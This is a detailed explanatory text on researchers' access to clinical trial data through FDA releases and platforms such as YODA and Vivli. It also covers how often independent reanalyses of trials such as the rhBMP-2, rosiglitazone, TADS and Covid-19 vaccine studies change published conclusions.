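Americans can also file freedom of information requests, but the process can be slow. In the largest recent request, a group of doctors and scientists asked in 2021 for the FDA's file on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, some 450,000 pages. The agency proposed to process 500 pages a month, which would have taken about 75 years. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered it to produce 55,000 pages a month.

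In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters in which it tells companies why it will not approve a drug as submitted. It added 89 more in September and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. Such letters would have been useful to the European doctors who kept prescribing reboxetine after the FDA had rejected it. The letters contain the FDA's reasons but not the study reports behind them.

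## YODA and Vivli: access by application

The EMA publishes study reports but not patient-level data, so researchers who want the records of individual participants usually have to apply for them. Since 2013 several platforms have handled such applications. A researcher describes a project, reviewers decide whether to approve it, and the researcher's institution signs a data use agreement, a contract governing how the researcher may use the data. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, one of the first of these platforms, began with a dispute over a product for back surgery.

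### Thirteen articles on a bone-growth protein

Surgeons treat some worn spinal discs by fusing the vertebrae on either side. To make the bones grow together, they traditionally used bone from the patient's hip, which meant a second wound. The American company Medtronic sells an alternative called Infuse, a collagen sponge carrying rhBMP-2, a genetically engineered protein that stimulates bone growth. The FDA approved it in 2002 for one type of operation on the lower back. Surgeons soon used it elsewhere in the spine, including the neck. By 2007 surgeons were using it in 30 to 50 per cent of American spinal fusions, as Richter reported in *Common spinal fusion product shown to be harmful in bold review* (2011).

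Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner (2011), in *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials*, reviewed 13 industry-sponsored articles covering 780 patients who had received the protein. None of the articles attributed any adverse events to it. They compared the articles with summaries the FDA had made public and with later studies, and estimated that 10 to 50 per cent of patients had such events, depending on the operation. They put the risk at 10 to 50 times the published estimates, though this multiple is loose because the published figure was zero. The trade publication Orthopedics This Week (2011) accused Carragee, who edited the journal in which the review appeared, of "advocacy journalism" and of leaving out facts.

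In August 2011 Medtronic announced that it would give Yale $2.5 million to oversee independent reviews of rhBMP-2. NEJM's *Yale Receives $2.5 Million from Medtronic for Independent Evaluation of rhBMP-2* (2011) described this as a response to intense criticism from the government, the press and academics. In October 2012, while the reviewers were still working, a US Senate committee report alleged that Medtronic had been heavily involved in shaping the journal articles, and questioned research by doctors who had received $210 million from the company over 15 years. According to the Star Tribune's *Long-awaited Yale study raises questions about integrity of previous studies* (2013), Medtronic denied improper influence and said most of the money had paid for the doctors' intellectual property.

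### Two teams, one set of records

Yale invited applications and chose two teams of specialists in systematic reviews, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. It gave both the same research aims and let each write its own protocol. In December 2011 both teams received Medtronic's records on 17 trials with 2,091 participants, of whom 1,077 had received rhBMP-2. They also got trial protocols, internal reports, short case histories of adverse events and 1,229 reports of suspected harm submitted to the FDA after the product went on sale.

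Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, describe how Yale kept the two review teams separate from each other and from Medtronic. The teams did not discuss their methods, and they sent their questions for Medtronic through a coordinator at Yale. The one exception was that a Medtronic representative was among the reviewers who commented on the draft reports. The teams published in June 2013, 22 months after Medtronic had agreed to take part.

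The table compares rhBMP-2 with bone from the hip or other control treatments. The Oregon team analysed operations from the front and back of the spine separately, whereas York pooled them. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with rhBMP-2.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at 24 months | 3.5 points lower on a 100-point scale (0.5–6.5) | Lower in operations from the front; no significant difference from behind |
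| Bones fused at 24 months | 12% more often (2–23%) | No significant difference: 1.05 (0.88–1.24) from the front, 1.16 (0.96–1.41) from behind |
| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer up to 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

The disagreement about fusion is smaller than it looks. York's estimate lies between Oregon's two, and its interval excludes zero effect largely because pooling gave it more patients. York checked whether the effect differed by type of operation and found no evidence that it did, which supports pooling. Oregon had a practical reason to analyze the operations separately, because they carry different risks and a surgeon has to choose one. York also obtained the records of a 106-patient trial that Medtronic had not sponsored. In *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (2013),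 the York team called the reduction in pain clinically insignificant. The Oregon team found "no proven clinical advantage", so a surgeon could act on either conclusion in much the same way.

Both teams found harms that the articles had missed or played down. York found that patients given rhBMP-2 were more likely to report pain at or shortly after surgery (odds ratio 1.78, interval 1.06–2.95). Oregon found more wound complications and more trouble swallowing after neck operations. But Oregon also found that the risk of any adverse event after lower-back surgery was similar with rhBMP-2 and with hip bone, at between 77 and 93 per cent over two years. The articles' figure of zero was therefore badly wrong as a description of how patients fared, though many of these events would have happened with the older method too.

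The cancer results are harder to interpret. Only Oregon reported them at 24 months, when the risk was 3.45 times as high with rhBMP-2. By 48 months both teams had risk ratios of about 2, with confidence intervals that included no difference in risk. These later results don't rule out the earlier one, because 3.45 also lies within both intervals. But the cancers were few and of different kinds, which one would not expect from a single strong cause. York called the evidence inconclusive, and Oregon asked readers to treat its own result with caution.

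Medtronic drew a more favourable conclusion. In its *First-of-Its-Kind Independent Review of INFUSE® Bone Graft Coordinated by Yale University* (2013), the company said both reviews had found outcomes equivalent to those with hip bone, which its original trials were designed to show. It said the advantage of Infuse was that it spared patients the pain of a hip operation, and it did not believe the data supported a causal link with cancer. The point about equivalence is fair, but the argument about pain is weaker, given York's finding on the weeks after surgery.

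### What the articles had left out

The York team also compared the patient records with the published literature. Rodgers, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data*, found 32 publications on 11 of the 17 trials. Pooled results on pain were almost identical whether they came from the publications or the records, and those on fusion were similar. But the literature contained only 533 of the 2,302 adverse events collected in the published randomised trials (23 per cent), and 122 of 1,108 (11 per cent) for trials of the licensed version, Infuse. Several articles reported only "serious", "related" or "unanticipated" events and didn't define the terms.

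The Oregon team judged the articles more harshly. It checked them against the protocols and internal reports, and found selective reporting, duplicate publication and a tendency to overstate the benefit. The two findings are compatible because an author can make one trial look better by choosing which outcomes to report, even if the average over all the published numbers is about right.

Carragee and colleagues had already exposed the problem, using public FDA summaries and later studies, before outsiders analysed the patient records. The records allowed outsiders to measure the gap and show that it lay mostly in the harms. Rodgers and colleagues report that analysing the records took no more resources than collecting and combining results from dozens of articles and conference abstracts. They add that the next best source would have been the company's confidential internal reports, which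 contained far more on adverse events than the articles.

Medtronic then let other researchers apply for the data. Four did, and Yale approved all of them. Two published their results, and the other two gave up for lack of time. Nobody applied after January 2014, so Medtronic withdrew the offer in the summer of 2015. By then surgeons had used the product on more than a million patients.

### How an application works

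In 2014, YODA took on a much larger partner, the health-care company Johnson & Johnson, which agreed to offer its drug trials except for the earliest safety studies. The company added its medical device trials a year later. YODA now lists more than 500 trials. Its only other current partner is Kenvue, formerly Johnson & Johnson's consumer business.

Suppose a psychiatrist wants to check how often patients developed movement disorders in trials of Risperdal, a Johnson & Johnson antipsychotic. She looks for the trials on YODA's list and, if one is missing, asks whether the company can supply it. She must belong to an institution that can sign a contract for her. She takes a short course on the contract, declares her interests, and submits a proposal with her question and methods.

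Members of the YODA team review the proposal without seeing the applicant's name or funder. They ask whether the purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge, and whether the requested data can answer the question. If they cannot judge the proposal's scientific merit, they consult outside experts and YODA's steering committee. Johnson & Johnson, also without knowing who the applicant is, checks whether it has the variables needed and whether someone has already done a similar analysis. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, stress that the final decision is Yale's. The company cannot reject the proposal, but it determines at an earlier stage whether it can prepare an unlisted trial for release.

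Her university then signs the data use agreement with Yale. She may not try to identify patients, pass the data on, or use them for anything beyond her proposal. She may not use them in a lawsuit or for commercial purposes. If she finds a notable safety problem, she must tell the company, which has a legal duty to inform regulators. The agreement lasts a year, and she can renew it.

She does the analysis inside a secure workspace, a remote computer that holds the data and tools such as R and Stata but does not let her copy the records out. YODA sends study reports to her directly, but it lets her download patient-level data only if she can show that the workspace is inadequate for her analysis. Afterwards she has to make her results public, preferably in a journal, and YODA posts a summary even if no journal publishes them. It also posts her proposal and the reviews. For five years she can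 return to the data to answer questions about her paper, but a new analysis needs a new application.

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com grew out of a website that GSK opened in 2013, which the Study 329 team had to use to apply for the electronic data. Other companies later joined. Each company checks whether it can supply the data, and an independent panel then reviews the proposal. The companies have kept the right to decline a request if they see a conflict of interest or a competitive risk.

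Vivli, a non-profit platform, started in July 2018. *Health Data Sharing Platforms* describes it as the world's largest repository of clinical trials. It handles requests for many sponsors, and each sets its own terms, which companies often print at the end of their trial papers. In *Werner helicase inhibitor for advanced microsatellite instability solid tumors*, a 2026 paper on a cancer drug, Roche states that a panel managed by Vivli assesses requests. Bayer says in *Safety and tolerability of long-term treatment with darolutamide* that it takes no part in the panel's decisions. Ionis, a smaller company, writes in *Eplontersen with and without background transthyretin stabilizers in transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy* that it manages access partly to avoid "competitive concerns".

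| | YODA | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose trials | Chiefly Johnson & Johnson | Several drug companies | Many sponsors |
| Who reviews the proposal | Yale, with outside experts if needed | An independent panel | Usually an independent panel |
| Can the company refuse? | Not once it has listed the trial | In limited cases | Depends on the company |
| Where the analysis happens | Secure workspace; download by exception | Secure workspace | Download or secure workspace, depending on the sponsor |

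### How many people apply, and what comes of it

In an early count published in *JAMA* in 2016, Navar and colleagues looked at three platforms, including YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, which together offered 3,255 trials. Researchers had submitted 234 proposals, about one for every 14 trials. The platforms had rejected few proposals, and hardly any applicants wanted to check a trial's original results.

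YODA's own figures come from a 2018 overview co-written by employees of Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, who have a stake in YODA. The figures are detailed, though, and not always flattering. By August 2018 YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson data. It had rejected none and asked for changes to 36, and eight were withdrawn or closed. Eighty-two projects had received data. Eleven of these had led to a publication, but researchers had abandoned 19 because they lacked the time or the statistical skill to work in the secure workspace.

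By January 2025 YODA had approved 431 proposals, which had led to 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* reports 215 publications from 166 projects a year later. Fewer than four in ten approved projects have therefore produced a publication, although recent ones have had little time to do so. Publication rates are low outside company data too. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that the US government's BioLINCC repository received 370 requests between 2000 and 2016, and that 30 per cent of them led to at least one publication.

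Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions more than 800 approved proposals, a third more than the figure given at its meeting the year before. The report describes them as approvals "this year", but the number may well be a running total since 2018, in which case Vivli approves around 200 a year. The report has no figures on refusals, waiting times or publications, which makes it hard to compare Vivli with YODA.

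YODA aims to decide on a request within 30 days and to supply the data within 30 days of the agreement being signed. On Vivli, Roche tells researchers to expect two to five months before approval. Eli Lilly gave an average of two to three months in *Predictive biomarkers for survival benefit with ramucirumab in urothelial cancer*. Access can take longer. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a team that planned to reanalyse trials behind European drug approvals and allowed a year to get the data. The team asked YODA for data from three trials in May 2020, but they were not yet available. YODA wrote in March 2021 that the team could request them, and they arrived that October, almost 17 months after the first request.

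The same team asked Vivli for data from six trials from three sponsors. Pfizer had bought the data from one trial, but Vivli first told the team that Pfizer did not have the data and referred the team to the original investigator, who no longer had any rights to it. Once this was cleared up, Pfizer refused access because it saw too little scientific merit in the proposal. The team's own legal department was also slow.

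### Choosing the trials

The oldest complaint about the platforms is that companies choose which trials to list. A platform's catalogue need not be complete, unlike the list that IQWiG demanded from Pfizer. Bayer's commitment covers only medicines and uses that the American and European regulators have approved since the start of 2014. If every company had set the same limit, researchers could not have used the platforms to check the trials of Tamiflu, paroxetine or reboxetine.

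Some companies also make the waiting period depend on the drug's approval. Lilly offers data six months after the drug's approval in the United States and the EU or after acceptance of the main article, whichever comes later. Ionis waits for the latest of three dates: a year after approval in both places, 18 months after the end of the study, and six months after publication. Read literally, such rules mean that data from trials of a drug that is never approved may never become available. The EMA, by contrast, publishes study reports even for drugs it rejects.

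Johnson & Johnson has the best answer to this criticism, because it offers older trials and lets researchers ask about trials that are not on its list. By August 2018 they had asked about 207, and the company could make 124 available. It refused most of the others under stated rules, because the trial was still running or had ended less than 18 months before, the drug was not yet approved, or the policy excluded that kind of study. For 11 trials, another company that shared the rights had not agreed. Johnson & Johnson never refused because it could not hide patients' identities. This is a decent record, but it does not show what other companies have left off their lists.

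### Working inside the secure workspace

GSK's remote system had slowed the Study 329 team badly, and YODA's early users had similar trouble. Ross and colleagues report that users found the platform difficult to navigate and slow to learn, and that programs sometimes closed and lost unsaved work. Three applicants withdrew because they could not download the data. At first the platform did not have enough "seats" for everyone with an approved project. YODA has since moved to one that does, though Joseph Ross, who co-founded YODA, told Clinical Leader that researchers still want more software and storage.

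YODA charges researchers nothing because its industry partners pay. Vivli's standard workspace is free for 365 days and then has a daily fee, according to Roche's statement in *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*. A two-year project like the reanalysis of Study 329 would outlast the free period.

Ross and colleagues know of no case in which anyone passed on YODA data. They also know of none among the recipients of the Medtronic data, who had downloaded the files and promised to destroy them later, so the lack of known leaks doesn't show that the workspace prevents them. These recipients were too few to prove much, but their record suggests that a contract with a university might be enough protection for many trials, and that platforms could allow downloads more often.

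### Combining trials from different companies

To help doctors choose between two arthritis drugs, researchers often have to compare trials owned by different companies. Of the first 100 requests to YODA, 45 were for meta-analyses. Researchers had difficulty bringing outside data into the workspace, so some had to combine Johnson & Johnson's patient-level data with summary results for the competing drugs. They lost much of the benefit of patient-level data, such as being able to define an outcome the same way in every trial.

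Vivli reduces the problem by letting a researcher ask for several companies' trials in one request. She still has to satisfy each company and wait for the slowest. Even when all the data are in one place, they have to be put into a common format. Medtronic's trials all tested the same protein, but their data formats differed, and researchers had to recode some of the files before pooling them. Common data standards help with newer trials, and Johnson & Johnson has routinely used one since 2003.

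### New questions instead of old answers

People who argued for access after Tamiflu and Study 329 mostly wanted outsiders to check companies' claims, but most applicants want the data to study new questions. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, for example, used 21 trials from YODA to test how well machine learning predicts which patients will go into remission. Such work is useful and gets more out of the time and risk that patients gave to the trials, but it does little to reveal whether a trial was misreported.

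YODA's figures are less discouraging than those of Navar and colleagues. In 24 of its first 100 requests, applicants listed validating earlier research as a purpose. But they could select several purposes, and the earlier research was not necessarily the trial whose data they requested, so probably fewer than 24 requests were meant to check that trial's results.

The platforms' defenders can say that the platforms didn't cause this. YODA lists confirming earlier work as an accepted purpose, and it had turned nobody away by 2018. Whatever the terms of access, a researcher gains less from confirming a known result than from finding a new one. Companies may also report more carefully when they know that someone could check, though figures on platform use can't show this. But the application's test of "scientific merit" suits a new hypothesis better than a plan to repeat an old analysis, and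 Pfizer used that test to refuse a team that wanted to do a reanalysis. The Study 329 team had objected for the same reason when GSK asked it for a new plan.

### The case for controlled access

Supporters of the platforms argue that patient-level data are too sensitive to put on a public website, and that a contract protects patients in ways that anonymisation alone cannot. A published file cannot be taken back, but Yale knows which researchers have its data, can end their access, and can enforce the agreements their universities signed. This protection matters most for trials in rare diseases, where anonymisation is hardest.

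They also argue that companies would not publish these data openly, so the alternative to controlled access is no access. No one can test this directly, but the record so far supports it. The EMA has yet to start publishing patient-level data, whereas Johnson & Johnson has put hundreds of trials on YODA since 2014, though no law required it. Low and colleagues write that companies fear lawsuits and careless or biased reanalyses, and the terms of the agreement address those fears. The National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022) credits YODA with easing a key barrier between researchers and industry.

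The terms that reassure companies can hinder critics, though. GSK posted the reports of Study 329 because New York's attorney general had sued, and a researcher could not use YODA data in such a lawsuit. She also could not post the patient records online for sceptics to check her work. Hanula and colleagues could download the Tamiflu reports, but to check a reanalysis based on YODA data, they would first have had to write a proposal and wait for approval.

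## How often a reanalysis changes the result

Outsiders reanalysed Study 329 and the Infuse trials because critics already suspected that the articles were wrong. These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, which researchers can estimate only from trials that nobody singled out for suspicion. Many trial teams do not share their data, so how often researchers obtain the data is a separate question from how often the published result holds up once they have it.

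The two rates matter because famous cases can give a misleading idea of how often results change. Reboxetine looked much worse once IQWiG had the unpublished trials. But *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* reports that adding 29 overlooked trials to 20 ordinary reviews did not change the pooled results on average.

### Reanalyses that someone chose to publish

*Reanalyses of randomized clinical trial data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) searched the medical database MEDLINE for every published reanalysis of patient-level data that asked the same question as the original trial. It found only 37 up to March 2014. Thirteen of these (35 per cent) reached a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat, or how many. Four reversed the direction of the effect, two changed its size and four changed whether it was statistically significant.

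Nine of the 13 reanalyses implied that doctors should treat more patients, three that they should treat different patients, and only one that they should treat fewer. HCPLive gives the example of a 2001 trial that found methotrexate ineffective for scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. Researchers later reanalysed the trial with a different method and reached a different conclusion.

This pattern probably depends partly on who did the work. Only five of the 37 reanalyses came from entirely independent authors. People with ties to a trial have a reason to look for a benefit that the first analysis missed, and less reason to publish a paper saying they were wrong. Journals may also be less interested in a reanalysis that confirms what they printed. Because the 35 per cent comes only from published reanalyses, it is probably too high for trials in general.

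### Trials chosen by a rule

*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals* (Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by taking every eligible trial from the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which make data sharing a condition of publication. There were 37 trials, 26 without industry funding. The researchers emailed the trial teams up to four times and received 19 datasets, half of them within four days. Two datasets lacked the labels needed to interpret them, which left usable data for 17 of the 37 trials (46 per cent). The researchers had decided beforehand that an effective policy should yield usable data for more than 80 per cent of trials.

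Nine of the other teams either never replied or stopped replying, and six refused. One team asked for £607 to prepare the data from its two trials, another was still discussing terms after seven months, and none of the teams cited patients' privacy.

Naudet and colleagues repeated the main analysis of each of the 17 trials with usable datasets, following the method described in the article. They fully reproduced the results of 14. One article did not explain its method well enough to repeat, and its authors did not answer questions about it. The other two had discrepancies that did not change the conclusion. In one, a trial of a brief therapy to prevent suicide attempts, the original analysis had treated several attempts by the same patient as separate observations. Correcting this left the hazard ratio (roughly, the risk on the therapy divided by the risk without it) at 0.17 and widened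 the confidence interval only slightly, from 0.07–0.46 to 0.06–0.49.

A related team then looked at company trials. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, which involved the long wait for data from YODA and Vivli, drew a random sample of 62 from the 292 main studies behind European approvals of 2017 to 2019. One researcher collected the data and the protocol. Another worked out an analysis from them without seeing the study report, the article or the company's statistical analysis plan, which was harder than repeating a published method. Two others compared the results, and if the conclusions differed, the analyst could consult the company's plan and correct his own.

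The team obtained data for 10 of the 62 trials (16 per cent), after a median wait of 253 days. The published conclusions held for all 23 primary outcomes in those 10 trials, though seven needed the extra check. In two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the estimated effects on blood sugar differed noticeably from the published ones, but the drug worked well by either estimate. The company explained that anonymisation had altered the data, so nobody could reproduce its figures exactly, even with its own code.

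This study found only 16 per cent of the trials reproducible, because the team counted the 52 trials whose data it did not get as failures. That is a reasonable way to measure what outsiders can check, but it does not show that the other 84 per cent were wrong. For 13 of the 52, the sponsor was still running an extension of the trial, and for nine it cited confidentiality. Forty of the 52 belonged to companies that had a data-sharing policy.

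Naudet has also tried to sample trials that companies already list on YODA, Vivli and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. His summary on Vivli, *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, reports that the team had reanalysed 21 of 62 trials when it withdrew its data requests early in 2024, after delays in peer review and in signing contracts. The first statistician reproduced the results of 18. A second statistician had yet to check the other three, so they may also be reproducible.

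| Survey | Trials in the sample | Data obtained | Result of the reanalyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebrahim and colleagues | 37 reanalyses already published | Does not apply | 13 changed the conclusion |
| Naudet and colleagues | 37 from two journals that require sharing | 17 usable datasets | 14 fully reproduced, 2 with small discrepancies, 1 impossible to repeat |
| *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* | 62 main studies behind European approvals | 10 datasets | All 10 reproduced |
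| Naudet, unfinished | 62 listed on platforms | 21 reanalysed before the project stopped | 18 reproduced, 3 awaiting a second check |

The two finished surveys that selected trials by a rule reanalysed 26 trials and reversed none of their results. By a rough calculation, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent. The trials whose data nobody obtained are a bigger source of uncertainty. Naudet and colleagues point out that authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share data, in which case the sample is missing the trials that most need checking.

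Journal policies have not solved the problem of access to trial data. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. For 334 of them, the researchers said they would share data, but only two of those teams had put a de-identified dataset on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 surgical trials published before the medical editors' joint sharing policy with 65 published after it, and found no sign that the policy had made a difference.

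### Recalculating, reanalysing and recoding

Most of the work in these surveys was recalculation, unlike the reanalysis of Study 329, so their results don't necessarily contradict it. To recalculate a result, a researcher takes the finished dataset and repeats the original analysis as described or planned. This will catch a programming error or a wrong number in a table. Such errors exist, as the therapy trial shows, but they did not overturn any results in these samples.

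A researcher can also keep the dataset and change the analysis, by choosing another outcome, another group of patients or another statistical model. Most of the reanalyses Ebrahim and colleagues collected did this. Eighteen used different statistical methods, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. The original authors may have calculated everything correctly and still reached a conclusion that depends on a questionable choice. The dispute over benefit in Study 329 was about how to analyze the data.

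A more recent example is a trial of heat-safety education for farm workers. Its critics wanted to account for the tendency of people in the same crew to have similar results. According to their comment, *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis render interpretations*, the trial team had promised to share data on reasonable request but did not provide them. The trial team instead reran the analysis itself to account for crews, and two of the three statistically significant effects in one model were no longer significant.

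Recoding goes back further than recalculation, to what the doctor or patient reported before anyone assigned it to a category. Le Noury and colleagues did this and found suicidal behaviour coded as "emotional lability". Recalculation would not have revealed it, because the company's total for emotional lability could have been correct. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which used data that had already been cleaned and coded. They thought this made a different conclusion unlikely, and they name Study 329 as a trial in which the earlier steps mattered.

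So reversals come from changing the analysis or recoding events, and rarely from redoing the arithmetic. The surveys also tested only primary outcomes, usually measures of benefit, whereas the articles on Study 329 and Infuse left out or disguised harms. A high rate of reproduction is therefore evidence that the arithmetic was right, but little evidence that all the side effects were reported.

An article's wording can also be misleading when its numbers are reproducible. One of the 10 reproduced company trials tested two doses of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, and every number in its article was reproducible. Under the protocol, the researchers could test the lower dose only if the higher one had worked. The higher dose failed, but the article still gave a P value of 0.027 for the lower dose and described the trial as "supportive evidence" that the drug was safe and effective.

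Even recalculation is less reliable for studies in which researchers choose patients from existing records than for randomised trials. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* reports an attempt to reproduce 150 such studies from the same health-care databases. The typical result matched closely, but the ratio of original to reproduced effect ranged from 0.3 to 2.1, partly because the articles did not fully explain how researchers had selected and analysed the patients. A trial's protocol and list of participants remove many of the choices about whom to include and how to analyse the data.

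### Rosiglitazone: counting heart attacks again

Rosiglitazone is a diabetes drug that GSK sold as Avandia. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled summary results from 42 trials and found that it increased the odds of a heart attack by 43 per cent (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03–1.98). The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was higher, at 1.64, but its confidence interval (0.98–2.74) just included 1, meaning no effect. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, describes the alarm that followed and the meetings where FDA advisers considered the evidence.

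The trials had recorded few heart attacks. If a trial has one heart attack in the rosiglitazone group and none in the control group, its odds ratio is infinite, and analysts have to leave the trial out, add a fraction of an event to each group or use a method that can handle zeros. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) warned in *Rosiglitazone* that results based on so few events can vary substantially with these decisions. A few heart attacks missing from the summaries could change the result as much as the choice of method.

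In *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020) used patient-level records from 33 GSK trials with 21,156 participants, obtained through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. For 29 of these trials, they could compare the records with the summary figures used in earlier meta-analyses. The records contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of the 29 trials and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five.

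Wallach and colleagues estimated the risk from the trials with patient-level data, then repeated the estimate after adding about a hundred trials for which they had only summary results. The table gives the odds ratios and their intervals.

| Outcome | Trials with patient-level data | With summary results from other trials added |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92–1.51) | 1.09 (0.88–1.35) |
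| Death from cardiovascular causes | 1.15 (0.55–2.41) | 1.12 (0.72–1.74) |
| Heart failure | 1.54 (1.14–2.09) | Not estimated |
| Heart attack, heart failure or death from any cause | 1.33 (1.09–1.61) | Not estimated |

The reanalysis found more heart attacks, but its estimate of 1.17 is well below the 2007 estimate of 1.43, and its interval is consistent with no effect. When events are missing from both groups, restoring them changes the count much more than the ratio. The patient-level estimate was somewhat higher than the 1.09 from the analysis that included summaries, and the researchers, quoted in Drug Topics, said patient-level data "might be necessary to accurately classify all adverse events". But the two estimates also cover different sets of trials, so the difference cannot be attributed to data quality alone. Only the heart failure result is clear, and another meta-analysis had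 already found that risk in 2007.

Patient-level data can be wrong or incomplete too. In June 2021 the *BMJ* published a correction to the rosiglitazone paper because its counts of deaths in four trials did not match other reports. In three of them, the counts differed by 28, 24 and 11 deaths. These differences are large for an analysis whose main outcome had fewer than 500 events.

Recoding does not always reverse a trial's result, as another trial of the same drug shows. European regulators had requested RECORD, a long-term study whose results, published in 2009, showed no increase in heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths compared with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA then asked for an independent review, and experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute re-evaluated the data. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that their results confirmed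 the original ones.

### A trial that no company ran

The Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggests that misreporting is not limited to trials with commercial sponsors. *Fluoxetine, cognitive-behavioral therapy, and their combination for adolescents with depression* (2004), the original report, describes 439 patients aged 12 to 17 who received fluoxetine, cognitive behavioural therapy, both or a placebo for 12 weeks.

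The results came out during the FDA's hearings on antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in young people. PsychiatryOnline quotes Peter Jensen, a child psychiatrist at Columbia University, as saying the results "should really put to rest the debate" about whether medication works in adolescents. The combined treatment did best. According to the published abstract, suicidal thinking became less common in all four groups, and seven of the 439 patients attempted suicide.

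Two decades later, Natalie Aboustate and colleagues at the University of Adelaide reanalysed TADS under the RIAT procedure, as outsiders had done with Study 329. In the university's *Adolescent drug trial reanalysed* (2025), Aboustate says they confirmed that the combination was superior, and that the trial had not convincingly shown a meaningful advantage of fluoxetine alone over placebo. She describes this as already known. The new finding was that serious adverse events, including suicidal behaviour, were more common on fluoxetine than the TADS team had reported.

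This resembles Study 329, in which reanalysis changed the count of harms but not the main figures on benefit. It is also consistent with an earlier review of the TADS publications, *Critical appraisal of adverse effects reporting*, which found that suicidal behaviour was the only adverse effect all eight relevant articles addressed. None of them identified common effects of fluoxetine such as weight changes and sexual problems. The TADS team did devote a whole paper to suicidal events, *Suicidal Events in the Treatment for Adolescents With Depression Study (TADS)* (Vitiello, Silva and colleagues, 2009), which covers when they occurred and whether anyone could have predicted them.

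There were so few suicide attempts that classifying a handful of cases differently can greatly change the comparison between groups, so the reanalysis is better evidence of poor reporting than of the exact size of the risk. It also does not show that fluoxetine fails in adolescents generally, since the pooled analysis of many trials mentioned earlier found that it reduced symptoms. Still, public funding did not guarantee a complete account of harms, even though the funder had no drug to sell. Academic investigators also have reputations and theories to protect, and they can choose what goes into an article.

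### The motivated reanalyst

Trial teams worry that people who dislike a result will search the data until they find an analysis that removes it. In one survey of trialists, 97 per cent were willing to share data for a meta-analysis but only 73 per cent for a reanalysis. One investigator told Naudet and colleagues that they feared "naming and shaming".

In PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, the trial team reported that cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise helped patients. Wilshire and colleagues reanalysed part of the data using the trial's originally proposed scoring and obtained "null outcomes". In a reply, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial team objected that the critics had preferred the older scoring without justification, left out one of the four treatment groups and had no clear analysis plan.

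The most concrete objection is to the critics' correction for multiple tests. To allow for chance findings, researchers commonly multiply each P value by the number of comparisons. The critics multiplied by five or six, but the trial team thought two was right. A P value of 0.015, for example, would still be significant if doubled to 0.03, but not if multiplied by five to give 0.075. The trial team says both treatments were significantly better than the comparison until the critics applied this correction.

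That is the trial team's account, and the critics fairly asked why the scoring had changed. But the episode shows that a motivated reanalyst can get a different answer from real data without making anything up. A motivated sponsor can do the same, as the four added measures in Study 329 show. The remedies for both are to fix the plan before seeing the data, work without knowing who received which treatment, and publish the code so that others can change one decision at a time. The team that reanalysed the European approval trials did much of this by registering its protocol in advance and keeping the analyst away from the published results.

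### Covid-19 vaccines: a reanalysis from public tables

The objection is most serious for vaccines, because a false alarm can lead people to refuse one that would protect them. In *Serious adverse events of special interest following mRNA COVID-19 vaccination in randomized trials in adults*, Fraiman, Erviti and colleagues (2022), including Doshi, reanalysed the Pfizer and Moderna trials using public tables of serious adverse events, without patient-level data. Two clinicians judged which types of event matched a list of possible vaccine harms that experts had drawn up before the vaccines came into use. The clinicians did not see how many events each group had.

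For the two vaccines together, Fraiman and colleagues calculated 12.5 extra events of this kind per 10,000 vaccinated people (interval 2.1 to 22.9), a risk ratio of 1.43. Neither trial showed a statistically significant excess by itself. When they counted all serious adverse events, the combined excess was 13.2 per 10,000, but the interval ran from 3.2 fewer to 29.6 more. They compared the excess with the Covid-19 hospital admissions the vaccines prevented in the trials, which were fewer, at 2.3 per 10,000 for Pfizer's and 6.4 for Moderna's.

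This last comparison is the weakest part of the paper. The trials followed people for only a few months, and the number of admissions a vaccine prevents depends on how much virus is circulating and how old the recipients are. The balance of benefit and harm is therefore different for a healthy 25-year-old in a quiet month than for an 80-year-old in a winter wave. The comparison also sets a broad list of events of widely varying severity against a single outcome.

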